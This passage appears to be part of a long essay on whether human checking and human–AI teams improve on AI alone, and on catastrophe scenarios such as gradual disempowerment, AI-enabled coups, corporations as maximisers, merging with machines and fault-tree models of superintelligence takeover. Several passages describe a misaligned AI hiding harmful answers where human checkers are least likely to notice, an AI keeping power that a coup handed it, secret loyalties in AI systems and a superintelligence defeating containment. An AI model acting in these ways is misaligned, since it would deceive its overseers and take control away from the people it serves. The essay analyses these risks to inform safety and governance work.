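| AI's accuracy | Errors corrected per 100 answers | Right answers spoiled per 100 | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15 | 2.5 | +12.5 points |
| 70% | 9 | 3.5 | +5.5 points |
| 90% | 3 | 4.5 | −1.5 points |
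| 99% | 0.3 | 4.95 | −4.65 points |

When the AI improves, the same person checking its work has fewer errors to correct and more right answers to spoil. If *c* is the chance of correcting a given error and *f* is the chance of spoiling a given right answer, checking stops helping once the AI's accuracy reaches *c*/(*c* + *f*), which here is about 86%. At 90% accuracy, a helpful checker must be more than nine times as likely to correct a given error as to spoil a given right answer, and at 99%, more than 99 times. In practice *c* may also fall, because the remaining errors are likely to be the hard ones.

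*Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023) gives an idea of realistic values. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, and showed them suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, some of them deliberately wrong. The last column applies the break-even formula to their results.

| Radiologists' experience | Right when the suggestion was wrong (*c*) | Wrong when the suggestion was right (*f*) | Break-even accuracy of the AI |
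|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 20% | 20% | 49% |
| Moderately experienced | 25% | 19% | 57% |
| Very experienced | 46% | 18% | 72% |

Even the very experienced radiologists would therefore have reduced the accuracy of an AI that was right more than about 72% of the time. They might have changed fewer of its right answers if they had known the AI was that good, but then they would probably have caught fewer of its errors too.

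Having a person check a machine's answers can be worthwhile even if it lowers accuracy, because some errors do more harm than others. At 90% accuracy, the checker in the earlier example is worth having if a corrected error would have done more than 1.5 times as much harm as a spoiled answer does. A doctor who sometimes orders an unnecessary scan but stops a fatal prescription easily meets that condition.

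A misaligned AI changes the calculation in the other direction. It would give harmful answers deliberately and try to put them where the checker was least likely to notice. A value of *c* measured on unintentional mistakes would then be too high for the answers that mattered most.

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer audits, and monitoring that alerts a person when something unusual happens, to having people approve everything an AI does. They expect that people asked to approve everything would stop checking properly, or that those who require such approval would lose out to less careful competitors. The formula doesn't measure how well audits and monitoring would work, but it does undermine any plan that relies on a person to improve every answer.

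### Chess teams and the 2024 meta-analysis

Chess was an early test of whether human–machine teams could keep up with machines alone. Garry Kasparov, who lost to Deep Blue in 1997, helped popularise games in which players could consult computers. In 2005 two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament against teams that included grandmasters. Kasparov concluded that a weak player with a machine and a good process could beat both a strong computer alone and a strong player with a machine and a worse process. Programs then improved until a human partner could add almost nothing to their moves, although people have often cited the tournament as evidence that human–machine teams have a lasting advantage.

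Research on other tasks also shows that the benefit of combining humans and machines depends on which is better alone. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and both together. They expressed the differences in standard deviations, where about 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.5 medium.

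| Comparison | Average difference for the team |
|---|---|
| Team against people alone | +0.64 |
| Team against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| Same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| Same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 |

People usually did better with AI than without it, but when the AI was better than they were, the two together usually did worse than the AI alone. Working together tended to hurt performance when the task was to choose between options and gave better results when the task was to create something, though only about a tenth of the results came from creative tasks. The experiments appeared between January 2020 and June 2023, so most of them tested systems far weaker than those of 2026.

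### Trials of 2025 and 2026

Medicine has the best recent evidence, because researchers can compare answers with a known diagnosis or an expert's scoring guide. *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (Goh et al., 2025) randomly assigned 92 doctors to work through difficult treatment decisions with or without GPT-4. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher and spent about two minutes longer on each case. GPT-4 alone scored about the same as the doctors who used it, but the 0.9-point difference had a margin of error of about eight points either way, so the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit or harm from the doctors' involvement.

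In one medical study, members of the public did much worse with AI than the AI did alone. Bean and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked them what might be wrong and where to seek help. Three language models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time when given the descriptions directly. People who consulted the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time, no better than a control group that used whatever they normally would at home.

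The checking formula describes people correcting finished answers, so it doesn't fit this trial well. Participants had to decide what to tell the AI, often left out important details, and sometimes ignored good suggestions. An AI that is right 95% of the time when it has all the facts can be right much less often when it relies on a worried patient to supply them.

AI has pulled far ahead on some of these tasks. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) compares the company's system, MAI-DxO, with a group of generalist doctors on simulated cases, which both worked through by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, the system was right 83% of the time and the doctors, who had reference materials, 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

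No doctors worked with the system, so the study can't show whether a team would do better or worse than the system alone. The separate scores don't show how many cases both the doctors and the system solved. If the doctors solved all the hard cases that the system missed, a team that always picked the right answer would reach 100%. If they solved only cases that the system also solved, the same team would stay at 83%. A real team could also fall below 83% by overruling correct diagnoses. To avoid that, doctors would have to be at least about five times as likely to correct a given error as to overrule a given correct diagnosis.

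Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported on MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with more than 100,000 women. In one group, two radiologists read nearly every scan. In the other, an AI sorted the scans by risk, and one radiologist read most of them while two read the riskiest, with the AI's marks to help them. Screening with AI detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 without it, and reduced the radiologists' reading by 44%. This is strong evidence that a well-organised team of radiologists and AI can beat radiologists alone. The trial did not test the AI without radiologists, so it cannot show how much the radiologists contributed.

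None of these trials found a team that clearly beat a more accurate AI working alone. Such teams may exist in work where people know things the AI doesn't, such as what a patient is afraid of or which supplier can be trusted. Medical test cases include most of the relevant facts in writing, which favours the AI.

### Beating a stronger machine

In a conflict, people may only need to find a machine's weak points, not improve on its answers. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to look for flaws in KataGo, one of the best Go programs in the world. Their program lost to amateurs, but it beat KataGo in more than 97% of games by steering them into positions that KataGo evaluated incorrectly. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games against a top program without a computer's help during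 play.

This is better support for Narayanan and Kapoor than any of the medical trials. A person who could not have outplayed KataGo beat it with knowledge that another machine had helped to find. But the researchers had unlimited practice against a copy of KataGo, which could not detect that anyone was looking for its flaws or repair them between games. A superintelligence in the paperclip story would try to deny people all three advantages.

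### Skills gained and lost

Working with AI also changes what people can do without it. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, examined 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021, using a strong Go program to estimate how each move affected the player's chance of winning. The quality of play had changed little for decades but rose markedly after AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Players also made more moves not found in earlier recorded games, and these new moves tended to be better than before.

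The players were therefore not just memorising the openings the machine plays most often. They still lose to the programs, so the improvement did not let them keep up. But a player who understands the game better is better able to judge when a program has made a mistake, which would raise *c* in the formula.

Go players had good reasons to learn, because they compete without a computer's help and can study its suggestions at leisure. Many people use AI just to get a task done. Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, gave nearly a thousand Turkish secondary school pupils different kinds of help with mathematics. Those with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did 48% better in practice sessions than pupils without one, but 17% worse when they later took an exam without it. Pupils whose chatbot gave hints instead of answers did much better in practice and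 about as well in the exam as those who had no chatbot.

Experienced professionals may lose skills as well. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced an AI to point out growths that can turn into cancer. In the three months before the AI arrived, doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of the colonoscopies studied. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of those they did without the AI. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience doesn't explain the fall.

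The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so changes in patients or workload may explain part of the fall. It still suggests that skills can fade within months.

People who rely on AI can also make mistakes while using it, without any lasting loss of skill. In Qazi and colleagues' *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed written cases with advice from a chatbot. For one group, the advice on half the cases contained deliberate errors. That group scored 73.3%, against 84.9% for the doctors whose advice was sound, even though all the doctors had taken a course on using AI critically.

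Doctors who lose practice also become worse judges of the AI's advice, so *c* may fall just as the AI's growing accuracy makes a high *c* more important. Hospitals could slow this by having doctors examine some patients without the AI and record their own diagnosis of others before seeing the AI's. Both measures take time and will look wasteful while the AI works well. But if a hospital had to switch its AI off, its patients would depend on what the doctors could still do alone.

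## Catastrophes in which humans and machines act together

A system that still needs people, like the imagined paperclip enterprise with paid staff, has to keep them alive and gives them ways to resist. Replacing the story's lone machine with a human–machine hybrid therefore removes some of the danger. But it also adds catastrophes that the story leaves out, in which people do much of the damage themselves or let it happen, without any machine having to rebel. Writers on AI, business and evolution have described at least five of these.

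### Institutions that gradually stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well largely because they can't run without them. Consumer spending makes up around 70% of American GDP, and for more than a century around 60% of GDP has gone to pay for labour. Companies make what people want because people have money, and most people have money because companies need their work. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. People also steer institutions deliberately, such as by voting or boycotting a firm, but the paper suggests that institutions' dependence on people may matter more.

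They expect AI to end it in roughly the following way.

1. AI becomes able to do most work better or more cheaply than people, including management and administration.
2. Firms and governments that hand work over to AI outcompete those that don't, so even reluctant ones follow.
3. People earn less, spend less and pay less tax.
4. Institutions lose their main reason to serve people, and people lose their means of correcting them.
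5. Losses in one area spread to others, as when companies use their new wealth to influence laws and public opinion.
6. People can no longer command resources or influence outcomes, and they can't reverse the change.

A catastrophe in which humans and machines act together does not require any AI to plot against anyone. Each system could do exactly what its owner asked, so making individual systems follow their designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent it.

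Countries that rely on oil revenue provide some evidence for step 4. Their governments depend less on taxpayers and tend to be less accountable to them, and AI profits could have the same effect elsewhere. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so institutions built beforehand may survive when a government no longer depends on its taxpayers. Paying everyone an income out of AI profits would help with step 3 but make step 4 worse, because people would then need income from a state that no longer depended on them.

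Kulveit and his co-authors distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may grow richer while their share of economic decisions shrinks towards zero. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials until some people can't afford necessities. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces a path to absolute disempowerment from widespread AI use to lost jobs to unmet basic needs. Kulveit's co-author David Duvenaud, in a quotation published by Wilbin, illustrates relative disempowerment with the English aristocracy. Aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, but they mostly missed out on the new wealth.

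Hybrids matter most at the start of the process. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, argues that workers will probably compete with human–AI teams before they compete with AI working alone. A translator might lose her job to a colleague who uses AI, and the colleague might lose his to the AI a few years later. When the translator loses her job, the change looks like ordinary competition between people.

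Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, draws a related distinction between decisive and accumulative risks. A decisive risk is the possibility of one abrupt event that destroys humanity or its potential, as in the paperclip story. An accumulative risk comes from many smaller disruptions, which weaken society until a shock it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse. She illustrates accumulative risk with an imagined 2040 in which fake news has made public debate nearly impossible, criminals break into household devices, surveillance is everywhere, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025.

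Institutions break down in Kasirzadeh's scenario, whereas in Kulveit's they may work better than ever but no longer serve people. Governments that watched only for signs of breakdown, such as bank failures or power cuts, could miss the kind of catastrophe Kulveit describes.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that both accounts include feedback that makes matters worse but omit feedback that might slow or stop the process. People notice what is happening to them and organise, as when English textile workers smashed machinery in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers went on strike over AI in 2023. Jedlička also doubts that disempowerment would happen everywhere at once, since the European Union protects workers more than the United States does and the Chinese Communist Party keeps tight control of the economy.

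This is Fuller's argument from adaptation, but based on organised conflict instead of inventiveness. It makes it hard to believe that people would lose power smoothly, but we can infer less from it about how the conflict would end. Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. A strike works only while the employer needs the strikers, so resistance would have to succeed before step 4 was far advanced. Differences between countries would protect people only if the countries that kept people in charge could withstand competition from those that didn't. A violent struggle between people who profit from AI and people who have lost their livelihoods to it could itself be a disaster.

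### A small group with an AI workforce

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes a catastrophe that somebody intends, unlike gradual disempowerment. Its summary notes that even dictators need other people to keep them in power, including soldiers to fight wars and civil servants to run the government. An aspiring dictator whose AI could do those jobs would not have to persuade anyone to do them.

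Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* names the leaders of advanced AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to try, and warns that they could succeed even in established democracies. It lists three things that would help them:

- an AI workforce loyal to one leader
- secret loyalties that are hard to detect, so that systems which seem to serve a government or an army actually serve somebody else
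- exclusive access to superhuman abilities in areas such as weapons development, strategy and cyberattack

A coup carried out with AI would not require a misaligned machine, because the AI would do what its user wants and the harmful goal would be the user's. Making AI more obedient could therefore make a coup easier unless somebody also limits whom it obeys. A general who commands a million loyal AI agents is also a blend of human and machine, but not the kind Fuller seems to have meant.

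A coup of this kind depends on the plotters having stronger AI than their opponents. If rivals, courts and loyal army units had AI of similar strength, the plotters would face the same sort of opposition that plotters face now. Davidson and his co-authors base much of their advice on this. They want AI companies to audit systems for secret loyalties and share their most advanced models with several parties, and governments to buy critical systems from more than one independent supplier.

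A LessWrong commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argues that a person who uses AI to seize power has to trust it to hand that power over, and can't easily use other people to keep it under control. If the AI were misaligned, it could keep the power for itself. The risks of human and AI takeover are therefore linked, because a failed human coup could lead to an AI takeover.

Attempts to prevent a machine takeover can also make a human takeover more likely. In an interview with the non-profit 80,000 Hours, Buterin warns against giving one organisation all power over AI, because this could create a Big Brother "from which there is no escape". Past dictatorships have ended when the ruler died or the soldiers changed sides. AI soldiers might never change sides and could keep enforcing a dead ruler's orders, so a coup that would once have led to a few decades of dictatorship might lead to a permanent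 one.

### Corporations as maximisers

In 2017 two science-fiction writers argued that the paperclip maximiser already existed. Ted Chiang, in an essay for BuzzFeed News, began with Elon Musk's version of the story, in which an AI built to pick strawberries covers the world in strawberry fields. Chiang thought the story described technology companies better than machines. He argued that such companies pursue growth single-mindedly and lack insight, meaning the ability to step back and consider whether their actions are a good idea. He suspected that Silicon Valley imagines superintelligence as unrestrained capitalism because that is the behaviour it knows best.

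Charles Stross made a similar case that December in a talk to the Chaos Communication Congress, a hackers' conference in Germany. He called corporations "slow AIs". A company needs revenue to survive, much as a mammal needs air, so companies with very different products all end up seeking revenue, which is instrumental convergence carried out by people.

On this view, a corporation becomes dangerous without anyone in it wanting harm. Investors reward growth, and a manager who puts something else first risks losing the job to one who doesn't, so the company keeps pursuing revenue even as its employees change. It then uses its money to resist rules that would restrain it. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of the tobacco industry, which spent decades influencing governments and public attitudes.

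Real companies are poor maximisers, however. Their departments disagree, their founders have consciences and other interests, and courts can fine them or break them up. Most importantly, they need staff and customers, and an engineer who reports a dangerous product to the authorities shows the insight that Chiang says companies lack. The comparison also can't show that fears of AI are misplaced, because the origin of a fear doesn't determine whether it is justified. If organisations full of people with consciences can still do great harm in pursuit of one measure of success, a machine without such people is more worrying.

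Chiang and Stross's argument is stronger when combined with Kulveit's. A corporation resembles the paperclip maximiser more closely as it replaces employees with AI, because each replacement removes someone who might have refused. The imagined paperclip company with paid staff would change in this way without anyone deciding to make it dangerous.

### People as parts of a larger organism

Evolutionary biologists call it a "major evolutionary transition" when independent living things become parts of a larger one that natural selection acts on as a whole. For example, the cells of animals and plants arose from the union of two microbes, one of which became the mitochondria that supply the cell with energy. In 2025 the biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg asked whether humans and AI might combine in a similar way. *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary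 Biology, 2025) summarises one future they imagine, in which people reproduce and supply energy while AI serves as the informational hub.

Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, explains how this could begin without anybody planning it.

1. A society requires everyone to carry an AI device that affects their chances of surviving and having children.
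2. When a child is born, the parents' algorithms are copied to the child's device.
3. Pairs of people and devices now differ from one another and pass on their traits together, so natural selection acts on the pair.
4. Over many generations, selection favours pairs whose two halves work well together. They come to depend on each other so much that the original rule is no longer necessary.

An experiment with bacteria shows how an outside rule can do this. Rainey's colleagues filled 60 small wells with equal numbers of red and green bacteria, which together looked yellow. Every 48 hours they discarded half the communities and used each of the other 30 to start two new ones. When they chose the survivors at random, the faster-growing green bacteria took over every well. When they kept the yellowest communities, both colours were still present after 35 rounds, although neither kind had needed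 the other at the start.

Those 35 rounds took 70 days. Thirty-five human generations, at 25 to 30 years each, would take 875 to 1,050 years, and AI changes beyond recognition within a few years. Natural selection is therefore much too slow to merge people with any particular AI system this century. Rainey (2026) also states in *Autogenic transitions in individuality* that today's language models don't meet the conditions. They change the circumstances in which people evolve, but people and models do not reproduce as a unit. He warns that a real transition could be easy to miss because AI would still look like a tool.

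In *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, Shi (2026) adds that becoming one evolutionary unit would not give people and AI one mind. Shi describes five levels of integration between them, from using a tool for a single task to sharing memories that both can maintain, use and revise. AI that helps people find and organise information is common today, while the highest level is "not established". Someone may be lost without a navigation app, but the app still only supports that person's thinking.

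People could lose their independence long before any transition was complete, though, and dependence can grow within a few years. Hochberg doesn't find this necessarily alarming. He says many of life's great transitions "involved a loss of autonomy" but led to more complex and stable forms of organisation. That may be true of cells, which have no plans to give up, but a stable organisation in which people no longer decided anything important could still be an existential catastrophe.

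### Minds that outcompete what people value

When Fuller asked in 2015 where the cyborgs were, Bostrom had already written about enhanced and uploaded minds as a source of catastrophe. His 2002 paper "Existential Risks" considers an upload, a digital emulation of a human mind. If one upload learned to improve itself before anyone else did, it might gain enough power to remake the world as it wished. The catastrophe would then begin with a human being, and the outcome would depend on what that person wanted and how the improvements had changed the upload.

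The same paper lists a slower danger, in which evolution wears away what people value. Bostrom developed the idea in "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004), which describes two ways this could happen among uploaded minds that compete for work and can copy themselves.

In one scenario, uploads replace parts of their own thinking with standard software modules that work better. Those that replace more of themselves win more work and make more copies of themselves. Eventually the economy contains enormous intelligence but no conscious beings. In the other scenario, minds remain conscious but have no time for anything except work. Humour, love, art and play take time and energy, and those who give them up outcompete those who don't. Bostrom raises the possibility that such activities survived among our ancestors partly because they showed an individual's health and talent. Uploads might have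 more efficient ways to check each other's abilities, and these activities would then no longer give them that advantage.

As in Kulveit's account, nobody in either scenario intends the result, but here the winners are humanity's own descendants. So even if a human mind might be better off outside the body of an ape, as Fuller suggests, leaving the body is no protection. It could expose minds to a kind of competition that bodies had prevented, because an embodied person can't quickly make a thousand working copies of herself.

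Both scenarios assume competition so fierce that small differences in efficiency decide who survives. Human societies have often been rich enough to support much art and idleness, and uploads who already owned most of the world's resources might do the same. It's also unclear whether consciousness can be replaced piece by piece. If the modules that took over a mind's work had experiences too, the outsourced economy would still contain consciousness.

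Bostrom thinks people could control this kind of evolution only through a "singleton", a single decision-making authority for the whole world, which might tax or restrain those who gave up everything for growth. This remedy creates a further problem, because Davidson and his co-authors fear that a small group might seize that much power.

### Coming to want what one expects

Most of these catastrophes could proceed without much protest if people's wishes changed along the way. In his 1983 book *Sour Grapes*, the social theorist Jon Elster called one such change adaptive preference formation, in which people stop wanting what they can't get, without deciding to. The title refers to the fable of a fox that can't reach some grapes and comes to believe they are sour. Elster distinguishes this from learning. Someone who has tried both town and country life may come to prefer the town, and will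 probably still prefer it if a cottage becomes available, whereas an adaptive preference tends to disappear once the missing option returns.

In his 2015 article for the IEET, Fuller calls adaptive preference formation "our primary existential risk", ahead of annihilation by something alien. He draws this idea from Langdon Winner's 1977 history of the fear of runaway technology, in which people feared becoming like machines more than being dominated by them. But Fuller then measures success by whether people, perhaps in the next generation, have changed their values enough to see the result as positive overall.

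That measure can't detect the risk he has just named. Suppose that 95% of good transitions would win the next generation's approval, and that because people adapt, 90% of bad ones would too. If good and bad transitions were equally likely to begin with, the probability that an approved transition was good would be

0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.90) ≈ 51%

The next generation's approval would have raised the probability by about one percentage point.

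Dismissing everything that people come to like would be just as unreasonable. A man who loses his sight and comes to love music more than painting has adapted well. Kulveit and colleagues point out that culture always shapes what people want, and that the modern Western idea of individual freedom would have seemed wrong or incomprehensible in many earlier societies. They think we can still judge how different ways of life affect people's welfare.

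Adapting to a loss can be a defence or a harm, depending mainly on whether the loss was avoidable. The blind man's change of taste doesn't keep him blind, but people who lost control of their government and came to dislike politics would be less likely to regain that control.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) summarises three kinds of disempowerment that the philosopher Bales distinguished. AI systems might dominate people by exercising power over them, incapacitate them by undermining their ability to get what they want, or disenfranchise them by playing the key role in deciding humanity's future. People notice domination and incapacitation because they usually hurt, but disenfranchisement may be comfortable and so easier to get used to.

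The same paper argues that humanity might keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI. This is a reasonable hope if what people care about doesn't change, but if they came to care only about what AI already gave them, they would count as having kept control without controlling anything.

Sienicki and Sienicki suggest a better test than approval. They count surviving people as permanently disempowered only if those people have lost their influence and have no realistic way to restore it. One can therefore ask whether people who stopped approving of an arrangement could still change it. For example, a town that let an AI run its buses would not be permanently disempowered if it kept the right to dismiss the AI and employed someone who knew how to write a timetable, even if its people became very fond of the AI.

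### Merging as a safety strategy

Some people see closer union with machines as a way to avoid catastrophe. In his 2023 essay "My techno-optimism", Buterin argues that if superintelligence is coming, people should try to be part of it, so that they remain participants rather than pets. They would begin by working more closely with AI tools, go on to brain–computer interfaces, and perhaps eventually upload their minds. Human judgement would guide every stage, which would reduce the temptation to leave high-level planning to machines. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Buterin says the big question is whether AI is "the next big tool" or the alternative to man. Merging is an attempt to keep it from becoming the alternative, but his interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suspects that this is a vain hope.

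Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, thinks the union of humans and machines is already well advanced. In Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition*, a chapter of his book *What Is Intelligence?*, he treats AI as the latest in a series of partnerships that includes farming, cities and the steam engine. He calls humanity "already collectively superintelligent", using the word more loosely than Bostrom does, because human achievements come from many people who each know a little. Few city-dwellers, for example, know how a flush toilet works. Since AI models learn from what people wrote, he considers them a form of human intelligence. He also notes that older forms of life have often survived alongside new ones, as bacteria did after more complex cells evolved.

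The January 2026 article *Becoming human in the age of AI* shares some of this optimism. It argues that the adaptive capacities that let *Homo sapiens* thrive on every continent will also shape how people and AI develop together.

This social picture of intelligence corrects the paperclip story, which puts all the ability into one machine. In practice, ability has come from large networks of people and tools. People who belong to such a network have ways to influence it, but that doesn't mean they control it. Agüera y Arcas himself writes that "dependency is vulnerability". In 1924, when half of American homes had electricity, a weapon that destroyed electronics would not have been a catastrophe for the country. He thinks the same attack a century later would quickly cause mass death.

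Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, examines whether mutual need would keep people safe. In this model, people and AI divide a fixed stock of resources. Let *s* be how many times more productive resources in human hands have become thanks to AI. People then need a share of 1/*s* to be as well off as they were before AI. Let *D* be the fraction of its output that the AI would lose without people's help, and *C* the damage people could do to it in a conflict, also as a fraction of its output. An AI that cares nothing for people will leave them better off than before only if

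*D* + *C* > 1/*s*

If AI has made resources five times as productive, people need a fifth of them, so *D* and *C* together must exceed 20%. If it has made them a hundred times as productive, the threshold falls to 1%. But if the AI no longer needs people and they can't hurt it, the left side is zero and no amount of growth is enough. Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee people a good deal, because an AI with enough bargaining power could pay them just enough to keep them working.

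Once people have no leverage, they depend on how much the AI cares about them. Let *k* be how much the AI can achieve towards its own goal with all the resources. Mohseni's results imply that the weight the AI gives to human welfare, as opposed to its own goal, must be at least

*k* ÷ (*k* + 0.63*s*)

| AI's productivity (*k*) | Productivity in human hands (*s*) | Minimum weight on human welfare |
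|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 24% |
| 10 | 5 | 76% |
| 100 | 5 | 97% |
| 100 | 50 | 76% |

The percentages depend on an arbitrary choice of units, so only the pattern matters. If the AI becomes more productive and people don't, it has to care about them almost exclusively, but how much it has to care about them stays the same if both become more productive at the same rate.

Mohseni assumes that AI will need people less as it improves and that it will always seek more resources. Either assumption could be wrong, since new kinds of work might keep people useful and an AI that needed few resources might leave people alone.

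The comparison with mitochondria is a less comforting argument for merging than it seems. In the future that Rainey and Hochberg imagine, people supply the energy, as mitochondria do in cells. Mitochondria have lasted inside their hosts, but most of their genes moved to the host cell's nucleus, which put the host in control. One single-celled organism, *Monocercomonoides*, lost its mitochondrion after it acquired another way to do the necessary work. Mohseni also mentions the horses and mules of the United States, most of which disappeared once farmers had tractors.

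An advocate of merging could reply that the model treats people and AI as separate parties, and that a true merger would leave nobody to bargain with. But the merged system would still have to decide what share of its resources to give its human parts. If the machine parts did nearly all the thinking, as the evidence on implants and human–AI teams suggests they might, the human parts would depend on the system to keep supporting them, much as separate people would, and the problem of alignment would remain inside the merged system.

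Mohseni also shows that people in general may not have leverage over an AI, even if it needs human help. If the AI can get the same help from any of several groups, they undercut one another, and each ends up no better off than if it had made no deal. A person who has merged with a machine could be in that position, because the system might need human brains but not hers in particular. People who merged with machines for safety would have to keep both the ability and the desire to withdraw together.

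## How to design catastrophe scenarios that include adaptation and hybrids

Most objections to the paperclip story concern what it leaves out. Scenario writers can add the missing parts, but just mentioning that people respond or that some have implants isn't enough. A useful scenario shows which responses could interrupt the disaster, how quickly people would have to act, and what might make those responses fail. Engineers and disaster researchers already have methods for this.

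### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

Disaster researchers often divide risk into three parts. A hazard is a source of danger, such as an earthquake. Exposure is how far people and the things they depend on are within its reach. Vulnerability is a weakness that lets the hazard do harm, such as buildings that collapse when the ground shakes. An earthquake may kill nobody if it strikes an empty desert or a city of well-built houses.

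Liu, Lauta and Maas (2018), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, apply this division to existential risk:

existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

Nobody has units for these quantities, so the formula can't produce a number. But it shows that people can reduce a risk without removing the hazard.

Liu and colleagues argue that researchers on existential risk concentrate too much on hazards, looking for a single event that could kill everyone and tracing a direct path from it to extinction. These researchers therefore tend to miss "boring apocalypses", in which a society collapses slowly because ordinary shocks hit it where it is already weak.

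Liu and his co-authors use superintelligence as one of their examples. Researchers usually locate the danger in a mind that is more capable than people and has the wrong values, so they try to predict when it will arrive and work out how to align it. Liu's group considers this work necessary but points out that much weaker AI could contribute to a catastrophe. AI surveillance, for instance, might help a totalitarian government find its opponents, or expose the hidden nuclear weapons that deter other countries from attacking first, though it might also catch someone engineering a pandemic.

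In the paperclip story, the hazard is the maximiser. Exposure includes every network, factory and bank account it can reach, and everyone who would accept payment from it. Vulnerabilities might include unpatched software, or staff without the authority to switch a machine off. The story describes the hazard but takes exposure and vulnerability for granted, as if the machine could reach everything and nothing could withstand it.

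Liu and colleagues also sort vulnerabilities by how people came to have them. Some result from omission, such as the lack of a defence against asteroids. Others result from negligence, such as the world's dependence on a few staple crops. People keep others on purpose. For example, a country may keep its nuclear missiles ready to launch as soon as a fallible warning system reports an attack, because this strengthens deterrence. The distinction helps a scenario writer judge whether people would repair a weakness in time. An intelligence agency that hides a software flaw so that it can spy on rivals may keep it secret even if an AI might use it too.

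The approach has spread beyond academia. According to Existential Crunch's *What could go wrong?*, a 2023 report from the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction looks for hazards that could combine with vulnerabilities and exposures to trigger a global catastrophe.

Liu and his co-authors accept that vulnerability and exposure hardly matter for a few overwhelming hazards, such as a physics experiment that made the whole region around the Earth uninhabitable. Yudkowsky and Soares would put superintelligence in the same group. In *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?*, published on the website for their 2025 book, they argue that securing the internet and the laboratories that make DNA "almost surely wouldn't work", because a superintelligence could start a religion, buy robots to build its own laboratory, or find a method nobody had foreseen. They conclude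 that people can realistically stop it only before it exists.

This argument is strong for a finished superintelligence but weaker for the period before that, when an AI may be dangerous while still needing human workers, power stations and computers. In the story Yudkowsky and Soares tell in their book, this period lasts about three years.

### How a fault tree works

A fault tree is a diagram that starts with an unwanted outcome and works backwards to the events that could combine to cause it. Engineers use fault trees to study systems such as nuclear power plants. Each outcome connects to its causes through either an AND gate, which means that all the causes must occur, or an OR gate, which means that any one of them is enough. If two independent causes each have a 30% chance, the outcome has a 9% chance with an AND gate and a 51% chance with an OR gate.

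Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew such a tree for a superintelligence that improves itself and takes control from humanity. At the top, AND gates join six conditions:

- A superintelligence gains a decisive strategic advantage, which requires that
  - AI can become superintelligent by improving itself
  - people build an AI that can start the process
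  - containment fails.
- The superintelligence then acts unsafely, which requires that
  - people fail to make its goals safe
  - it does not make its own goals safe
  - nothing deters it.

If any condition is missing, this kind of catastrophe doesn't happen. Barrett and Baum give no probabilities because they think they are too uncertain to estimate without much more research.

Lower in the tree, they divide containment into limits on takeoff and restrictions on the superintelligence that results. They first write that containment fails if either part fails, but then that the machine gains its advantage only if it takes off and nobody contains it afterwards. If each part independently had a 30% chance of failing, the first description would make failure 51% likely, and the second, which requires both parts to fail, 9%. The second fits their definition of containment better. A reader could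 easily miss the difference in an ordinary story.

The tree includes human responses as a set of interventions. Review boards could stop risky projects, researchers could work on safety, and developers could confine an AI or use other AIs to restrain it. People could also enhance themselves by using brain–computer interfaces or uploading their minds. Barrett and Baum expect enhancement to help mainly in a slow takeoff, because even enhanced people could not keep up with a fast one. They also warn that enhanced people might build an unsafe superintelligence themselves. Because they count emulating a human brain as one route to superintelligence, a hybrid in this tree can either help prevent a catastrophe or cause one.

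The largest gap is containment by the rest of society, which Barrett and Baum mention in a footnote but do not model. Most of what Fuller means by adaptation is containment of this kind. Banks might freeze the machine's accounts, engineers might cut its power, and its employees might walk out. Barrett and Baum also assume in their model that losing control to a superintelligence is not in itself a catastrophe. Anyone studying disempowerment would need another tree with that outcome at the top.

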